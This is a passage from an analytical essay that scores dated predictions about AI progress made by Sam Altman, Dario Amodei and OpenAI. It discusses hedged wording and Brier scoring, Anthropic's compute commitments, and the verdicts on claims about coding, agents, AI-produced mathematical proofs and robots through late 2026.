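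Altman also writes in the essay that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". Only 260 of his few thousand days had passed by then. Even if he meant just 2,000 days, 1,740 remained, so unless he had changed his mind, "close" could mean nearly five years.

Altman gave no date for the singularity, which usually means the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes impossible to predict. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did date his version, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman instead described a smooth curve on which "the singularity happens bit by bit". He opened the essay by saying that "the takeoff has started", and in July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that on Altman's view people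 could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group proposed a condition that AI could fail to meet, telling the magazine that it would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which it had not done.

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a short post from September 2025, Altman wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." He wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, though reaching that rate would take years. At that rate, the factory would supply the 10 gigawatts in ten weeks and, in a year, slightly more than the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic had asked the government to plan for across the whole industry by 2027. Altman didn't say when the factory would reach full speed, so the post gives no date for the cure.

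### OpenAI's own forecast

In November 2025, OpenAI published an unsigned forecast, *AI progress and recommendations*. The company expects AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries". OpenAI is "pretty confident" that it will have systems that can make more significant discoveries from 2028 onwards, though it "could of course be wrong".

This covers the same ground as Altman's sentence about novel insights, but OpenAI also says how big the discoveries will be, so a major result in 2026 would show that it had been too cautious. If AI had produced no discoveries that year, the company would have been wrong, since it wrote "expect" rather than "may". The forecast doesn't cover 2027, and its later part is harder to test because "2028 and beyond" has no end date and OpenAI doesn't say what separates a very small discovery from a significant one.

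OpenAI also wrote that AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and that it would "soon" do tasks that take days or weeks. It thought that existing systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. It estimated that the price of a given level of AI was falling about 40-fold a year, compared with 10-fold in *Three Observations*. At that faster rate, the ten-billion-fold drop used in the 2035 calculation would take a little over six years instead of ten.

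A few weeks earlier, the company had set itself more exact targets: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that the company met that goal on time. The researcher would choose its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. A company may set a goal that it has only an even chance of reaching, but these goals are still more informative than most of the essays because each has a target month.

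Altman made a softer prediction in a 2026 post he signed with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside the company's researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this as a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki gave a social reason, writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But they kept "build an automated AI researcher" as one of the company's three main goals, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still aiming for March 2028.

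The softer wording is easy to satisfy. By mid-August 2026, according to figures that Kahn quotes, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Measured by working time, AI was already doing about three quarters of the research, 19 months before the deadline. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's, and people still set the priorities, but the wording doesn't define how to measure a "significant fraction".

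### From "conceivable" to "almost certain"

Altman made his firmest statement about superintelligence in *Ten years*, the anniversary message he signed for OpenAI on 11 December 2025: "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence". That sets an outer limit of December 2035, 4,096 days after he published *The Intelligence Age*, and rules out the longest reading of his prediction in that essay. Together, the two predictions imply that he expects superintelligence between early 2030 and late 2035.

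He had also given it ten years in May 2023, so by the end of 2025 his deadline had slipped by about two and a half years, from 2033 to 2035. Over the same period he dropped nearly all of his hedges, calling it "conceivable" in 2023, "possible" in 2024 and "almost certain" by the end of 2025. Amodei kept his hedges and held his window roughly steady.

Altman's prediction is confident enough that if 2035 ends without superintelligence, he can't reply that he had only called it possible. He could still dispute the definition, since the one he signed in 2023 is too vague to settle the matter. Taken literally, his "we" also means that he was predicting OpenAI would build superintelligence, so he would not be right if a rival built it alone.

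Altman's most recent essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, contains no date. They write of approaching superintelligence, but mainly discuss how far it should be allowed to go. They want to limit how smart it becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing each capability threshold. Altman came closer to a date in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), where he added that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become.

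The proposal still makes his earlier dates harder to test. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. A year earlier, Altman had written as though research were the only obstacle. If governments and companies adopt limits like these, superintelligence could fail to arrive by 2035 because people chose to wait, and it would then be hard to tell whether he had been wrong about the technology.

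### Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Hassabis

Other chief executives have written less about dates. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly for now. The only date he gave was the end of the decade. He expected that whether superintelligence would give individuals more power or replace much of what they do would be settled by then. He didn't say when superintelligence would arrive, so this prediction could be right even if it came in 2040.

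Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, described what he calls humanist superintelligence in a November 2025 essay: very capable AI that stays within limits and works on particular human problems, such as medical diagnosis. He gave no year for superintelligence, but he predicted cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI playing a large part. Solar panels and batteries were getting cheaper long before AI could help, so even if the energy prediction comes true, it may be weak evidence about AI.

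Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has mostly given his dates in interviews, where a follow-up question can change what an answer means.

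## How can a hedged prediction be judged right or wrong?

Readers have to judge from the hedge how far an author has committed himself to a prediction. Most of the dated claims from Amodei, Altman and their companies use one of four wordings, and some of these wordings make a claim much easier to prove wrong than others do.

| Wording | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "could, as early as" | Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Arrival before 2026 |
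| "may" | Altman, June 2025: 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" | Non-arrival in 2027, but only slightly |
| "will likely" | Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely see" AI with novel insights | Non-arrival by the end of 2026, though one miss is forgivable |
| "we expect" | Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Arrival at any other time, or never |

If a forecaster calls ten events "likely" and seven of them happen, the forecaster has used the word well, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad judgement. "We expect" is a stronger claim, because authors use it for the outcome they would plan around.

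The earliest-date claim is the hardest to refute. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, Amodei would have looked prescient. If it arrives in 2029 or 2050, he can point out that he allowed for "much longer", and if it never arrives, he can say that it could have. Only arrival before 2026 would have contradicted him, so no event since 1 January 2026 could make his claim false. A critic could still argue that the chance was always negligible, but that dispute is about the evidence available in 2024. The claim was still useful, because governments may reasonably prepare for something that has only a small chance of happening soon.

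Journalists sometimes drop hedges, as Anthropic did when it summarised its White House filing. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few, but Fortune (2026) reported that he had said AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. A year earlier, TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* had turned a sentence about the first AI agents into a forecast of AGI in 2025. Amodei also misremembered his own wording in February 2026, when he recalled having written that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he added that it was a hunch and might be off by a year or two.

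### What one event can show

Suppose an optimist gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives it 5%, and a reader starts out thinking each equally likely to have the odds right. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic had given that outcome a 95% chance and the optimist 75%. The ratio is only 1.27, so the reader should now favour the sceptic by just 56% to 44%. If it does arrive, the optimist had given it five times the sceptic's chance, so the reader should favour the optimist by 83% to 17%. It would take seven non-arrivals, on unrelated questions with the same odds, to outweigh one arrival.

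Forecasters often judge a stated probability by its Brier score, which is the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Optimist (25%) | Sceptic (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |
| It doesn't arrive | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |

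The sceptic wins by 0.06 if nothing arrives and loses by 0.34 if it does. If the optimist has the odds exactly right, powerful AI would arrive in 250 out of 1,000 situations like this one, and the sceptic would still get the better score in the other 750. Over all 1,000, though, the optimist would have the better average, 0.1875 against 0.2275, because the sceptic's occasional losses are so large. A single result can't show which of them judged the odds better, so published scorings of many forecasters on many questions are more informative.

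Amodei's essays provide few separate predictions to judge. In six texts he has predicted when powerful AI will arrive, but because all six concern the same event, they will mostly turn out right or wrong together. Altman's essays provide more because he often names new milestones, and his predictions about agents, insights and robots can turn out differently.

A single outcome can still count heavily against a very confident forecast. If Altman's "almost certain" means 95%, and 2035 ends without superintelligence, he will have given that outcome a 5% chance, a tenth of the chance given by someone who said 50%.

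### The probabilities Amodei has given

Amodei's essays describe the odds of powerful AI in words, but he gave Dwarkesh Patel numbers in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said "I'm at 90% on that" about a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed about five points of the remaining doubt to possible upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other five reflected uncertainty about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. About half an hour later he put his confidence in the ten-year forecast at "99%, 95%", so even his explicit numbers are rough.

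Patel also pressed him for a year. Amodei had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. That puts his even-odds date between February 2028 and February 2029. Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029, and Amodei was now giving that roughly even odds. He may have meant something stronger, because he later spoke of "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years.

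A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the hunch can't help or hurt his record much. The 90% forecast would score 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong, but its deadline is February 2036.

High confidence about AI deserves some suspicion, whoever expresses it. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that he asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When asked how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, the readers gave such narrow and conflicting ranges that at most half could be right, whatever the answer, although a range of 0 to 100 was certain to contain it. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. Amodei knows far more about AI than most of those readers, but expertise doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 90% confidence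 come true 90% of the time.

### Why doesn't Anthropic buy more computing power?

Patel also checked Amodei's dates against Anthropic's conduct. He asked why, if a country of geniuses was one to three years away, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get.

Amodei replied that a company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power to match, and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. If growth ran a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion to pay for that computing power. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would have $250 billion. The company would also go bankrupt if it bought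 computing power for geniuses in mid-2027 and they arrived in mid-2028.

He was also less sure about the revenue than about the technology. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly five, after powerful AI arrived for revenue to reach the trillions. New drugs have to be tested in trials and manufactured, and large companies are slow to adopt new tools.

Patel was not persuaded. He put human wages at about $50 trillion a year and said he would happily spend $5 trillion on computing power to run a real country of geniuses. If existing firms were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei seemed to him as cautious as someone who expected trillions in value to be about ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that trillions in revenue wouldn't come before 2030.

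Amodei's caution fits his hunch. Someone who sees even odds of an event by a given date shouldn't stake a company on it, because the company could go bankrupt in 2028 if the event didn't happen until 2029. His caution fits less well with Anthropic's blog post. A company that firmly expected powerful AI by early 2027 would have had good reason to order much more computing power for 2027, though slow adoption by customers and scarce chips would still have limited the order.

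Amodei also estimated that the industry as a whole would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. By these estimates, AI companies together are preparing for something like his timeline, even though no single company is risking everything on it.

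Spending is only a rough guide to belief, however. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30. Yet Altman predicts superintelligence later than Amodei predicts powerful AI. Part of the difference in spending probably reflects different appetites for risk.

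Amodei turned out to have bought too little computing power. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, roughly tripling in three months. The company ran short of computing power and turned to Elon Musk, a rival, for more.

Anthropic then committed itself to far more. In October, Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of its contractual obligations even if it doesn't use what it bought. The following month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported the new total of $900.9 billion from an amended stock market filing. About half falls before the end of 2030, which averages a little over $100 billion a year, roughly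 a tenth of the annual bill Amodei had warned about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

Such contracts are weak evidence that Amodei expects powerful AI in any particular year, because they could also pay off if AI became extremely useful without ever meeting his definition of it. But he would be reckless to sign them if he privately expected progress to stall.

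### Motive and inside knowledge

Spending on this scale requires investors, and early dates help to attract them. TechSpot noted that Altman published his "a few thousand days" prediction while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. Executives also have some reason to avoid dates that are too early, because a company that plans around one may end up with data centres it can't pay for.

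Executives also see new models early. Amodei wrote that his sense of the pace came partly from "how even the next few months of models are shaping up". Seeing models a few months early should help him much more in predicting next year's models than in predicting the world of 2035. Neither the motive nor the inside knowledge is enough to show how accurate the executives are, so we have to compare their predictions with what happened.

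### Rules for scoring the essays

The comparison is fair only if the rules stay the same whatever the result. Four are enough for these essays:

1. Quote the hedge. Whether an event happened is a separate question from how much a miss should count against the author. If no general-purpose robots appear by the end of 2027, the event will have failed to occur, but Altman will lose little because he wrote "may".
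2. Fix the resolution criterion, which is the observable condition that decides whether the prediction came true. Patel agreed that Amodei had correctly predicted AI that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He was still disappointed, because he had assumed that such a system could automate much of white-collar work. The author's own definition should decide such cases where one exists. For powerful AI, Amodei has also offered an informal test, that "we would know it", but his six properties are easier to apply, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has worked out a more detailed test of Anthropic's prediction. Altman's remark that we are "in the singularity" has no criterion, so nobody can score it.
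3. Give the due date. "In 2025" means by 31 December 2025, and "within five years" means by the fifth anniversary of publication. A prediction can come true early, but it can't fail until its time is up.
4. Separate true, false, partly true and not yet due. "Partly true" covers a claim with two parts of which only one happened, or a claim that holds on a loose reading but fails on a strict one. If agents joined the workforce in 2025 but didn't materially change what companies produced, Altman's prediction would be partly true. An earliest-date claim with no later limit can't become false by waiting, so the most anyone can record is whether the event had happened by the date he named.

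## Which of the dated predictions have come due, and how did they turn out?

By early December 2026, events had settled six of the dated claims from Altman, Amodei and OpenAI, and three more had not yet come due. The table leaves out powerful AI because judging that prediction requires checking Amodei's six properties one at a time.

| Claim | Due date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025, spoken: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | False |
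| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | 31 December 2025 | Partly true |
| Altman, March 2021: programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | 16 March 2026 | True |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | True, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can figure out novel insights | 31 December 2026 | True |
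| OpenAI, November 2025: AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 31 December 2026 | True, but far too low |
| Altman, June 2025: robots that do real-world tasks | 31 December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | January 2031 at the latest | Not yet due |
| Altman, March 2021: programs will do assembly-line work | 16 March 2031 | Not yet due |

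### Legal documents and medical advice

This prediction of Altman's came true. By March 2026 people had for years been pasting contracts into chatbots and asking them about symptoms, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam in 2023.

The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI counts the claim as a failure because no system reliably does this work to a professional standard without human oversight. Altman didn't say that systems would meet that standard or work without oversight. The site also gives the deadline as 2025, which is a year too early, and counts his prediction about assembly-line work against him, though it isn't due until 2031.

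It's fairer to complain that his prediction was too easy to meet, because he didn't say how good the advice would be. Even terrible medical advice from a program would have made him right, but the advice got much better than that. In June 2025, Mowshowitz thought doctors who rejected an AI's diagnosis were arguably already making the results worse.

### Agents in the workforce

Agents did join the workforce in 2025, mainly in programming. Software companies used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for real work, and both could edit files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. Newport's complaint that agents never arrived is much more accurate for the hotel bookings and paperwork OpenAI had talked about than for coding.

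There is far less evidence that AI agents materially changed what companies produced. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, people were using AI help for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected about 4%, so adoption was faster than they predicted but still small. If those tasks were of average length and AI cut the time they took by a third, companies would have saved about 2% of their working time. The 5.7% also includes people asking a chatbot for help, so agents contributed even less.

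Even in software, the gains were hard to find at first. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small, the developers already knew their code very well, and the models soon improved, so it is weak evidence about coding in 2026. But it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

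Altman relied on such estimates in June 2025, when he wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange, answered that pay lags output by years. That is true, but a company whose staff produced twice as much should notice the increase in its own output much sooner.

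The big changes came in 2026, mostly at the companies that build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Ten times as much code doesn't make a product ten times better, but an increase of that size is surely material. Todd found no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by October 2026.

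Half of Altman's prediction came true on time. The other half came true about a year late at a few AI companies and hasn't yet come true for companies in general. He had written only that it "may" happen, so the miss counts only slightly against him.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his most exact short-range prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, not in an essay. He said, with almost no hedge, that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code.

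By September 2025, AI was not writing 90% of code, at least not across the industry. The LessWrong user jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year, marked the prediction false "in the relevant sense". She didn't count raw lines, because a simple script can generate millions of them. She considered the code that large technology companies accept into their products, and expected that AI had written less than 90% of it.

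Readers of her post argued about whether the claim had at least come true inside Anthropic. One linked to an analysis finding that it hadn't, even by lines of code. Another thought Anthropic might be the wrong company to check, because AI should write the largest share of the code at companies that do routine, repetitive programming. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and among some of its customers, though he called it a weak criterion. He didn't mean that companies could do without 90% of their engineers.

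AI almost certainly writes at least 90% of the code at Anthropic now. By Clark's figure, the total amount of code has grown almost tenfold, so AI would be writing almost 90% of it even if researchers still wrote as much by hand as they used to. They presumably write much less by hand now, which would make AI's share higher. The same can't be assumed of a bank or a hospital, where staff have older systems and less freedom to hand work to an AI.

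Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. That rule fits this case well. Eighteen months from March 2025 was September 2026, a month before Clark gave his speech. Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date, which listeners could tell within half a year because he had given a specific timeframe.

### Novel insights: from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

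When Altman predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, there was little evidence that it could, and that remained true for months. In September 2025 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said that GPT-5 had given him a useful step in a proof after several wrong attempts. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good.

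In October 2025 Kevin Weil, by then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged that AI was working at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

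That was out of date four months later, when OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved the result within weeks.

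By August another OpenAI model, Astra, had solved ten more open problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said it had also tried other major problems without success. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes him as adding, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)". The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of those seven problems since 2000.

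About five weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The AI showed that it can, by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the argument in 88 hours. Writing and checking a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

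OpenAI's staff didn't supply the mathematics, but the attempt wasn't wholly independent of other people's work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in August. Willison (2026) describes the dispute. OpenAI launched its attempt after hearing rumours of a solution, and Buckmaster says the company first prompted its model after news of his work had reached it. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data. When he asked again whether it had been trained on his Codex sessions, he got no answer. The proof is correct either way, but these circumstances make Navier–Stokes a poor example of a machine having an idea by itself.

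Much better examples came in October. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt telling it to solve the problem even if it was an open one. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, using about three hours of computing for each solution. It failed on most of the problems. OpenAI later withdrew only three of the manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

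One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with a long list of rules, each linking two unknowns so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, it's easy to find. Khot conjectured that when no solution does, no fast method can distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can be obeyed together from one in which almost none can (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP). It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, no fast method can do better than the standard approximate ones.

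Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In his post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported her view that the AI had invented a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a Lean version. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) shows that by the end of the month Moshkovitz was giving a talk on the proof and OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain hard problems must take to solve. The blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) joked that a textbook by one of its writers now had three obsolete chapters.

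### How the Riemann proof came about

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where its value is 0) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on one straight line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that kept narrowing further up the plane. OpenAI's model then proved that a strip of fixed width contains none. This result is known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the model needed more than one prompt to prove it.

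On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which also covers a generalised form for a wider family of functions. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He steered Claude towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. This proof therefore had much more human guidance than most of the October ones. Near the end Claude went beyond mathematics that Alpöge had mastered, and he admits that he doesn't yet understand all of it.

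He released 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in a post that Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes. Lean can check a proof that nobody could read in a lifetime. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so messy code doesn't make the proof less reliable. Before such checkers, a proof that long would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have known whether it was right. People still have to check that the final theorem is the one they wanted and that the kernel itself is sound.

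The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, did both within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. The communities then ran several separately written checkers, so an error would have had to get past all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained code that could interfere with them.

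Another major result followed three days later. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant has some minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs have Lean versions.

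On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space continuously deformable into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed counterexamples, and Lean has verified the main result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the six papers.

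### Is a proof an insight?

Some mathematicians would say that the AI has produced few insights despite its many answers. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the manuscript could help the field after some serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

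That is a loss, since mathematicians value hard problems largely for the ideas that solving them produces. But Altman predicted systems that can figure out novel insights, not systems that explain them well. A person who solved a 90-year-old problem and wrote up the solution badly would still have had the insight.

The objection that the AI only recombines what people already know is tougher, and partly true. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Most human mathematics fits that description too. At first glance, though, he thought the full Riemann proof was completely different, which agrees with what Moshkovitz found in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

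Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reported that by early December people had cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and that Fields Medal winners were starting to understand it.

Nearly all the strongest evidence comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a machine can check an answer without an experiment. Clark lists drug candidates and viruses that researchers have designed with AI, but in those cases people chose the goal and the designs have to be tested in a laboratory. Results in physics are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, according to Defector. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest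 mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These limits don't count against Altman's prediction, which named no field. He said "likely", and on any reasonable reading of "novel insights" the prediction came true with months to spare.

### OpenAI's forecast was too low

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" the following year. These started within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* described an open problem in algebraic geometry that GPT-5 had solved without human input before the end of 2025, using techniques from an unexpected part of the field. OpenAI expected the next stage from 2028. If the May result on distances was significant, as Quanta thought, that stage began more than 19 months early.

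The company's forecast underestimated 2026. Anyone who planned by it would have expected AI to prove minor lemmas that year, but AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The forecast wasn't literally wrong, because an AI that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture can also make very small discoveries, and "2028 and beyond" didn't rule out larger ones sooner. Altman's vaguer sentence looks better in hindsight only because he never said how large the insights would be.

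This error matters for how much to trust the companies, because OpenAI had good reason to talk up its models and still underestimated them badly. Weil's embarrassment a few weeks earlier may have made the company cautious. Seeing new models early also seems to help with prediction for a few months at most, since OpenAI's own researchers hadn't been able to solve a Millennium problem in August and could in early September. The company's more modest target, a research intern by September 2026, turned out about right. OpenAI says the system can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though the company set the goal, designed the measurements and announced the result.

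### Robots in 2027

Altman's prediction about robots doesn't come due until 31 December 2027, though on a loose reading it may already have come true. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot has only about a two-in-three chance of handling ten parts in a row without a failure, and would fumble 20 parts on average in a shift of 500.

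A production line is also orderly and repetitive. The evidence is weaker for varied work in unprepared places, which is presumably what Altman meant. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built specifically to control robots, but few people would trust a machine that fails that often with household chores.

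Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, and jessicata recorded the forecast for later scoring. The two results above are a demonstration and a simulation, so they don't contradict him. The Mercedes trial is a good sign for Altman's older prediction that programs would do assembly-line work by March 2031. It would be enough to confirm the 2027 claim if one company used such robots for ordinary paid work, on a variety of tasks and without engineers standing by.

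### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that AI could disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Counting from publication, that period runs from January 2027 to January 2031, so it hasn't begun. This is another claim that is hard to refute, because Amodei said only that AI "could" do this. "Disrupt" makes the claim vaguer, since it might cover jobs that change a great deal as well as jobs that disappear.

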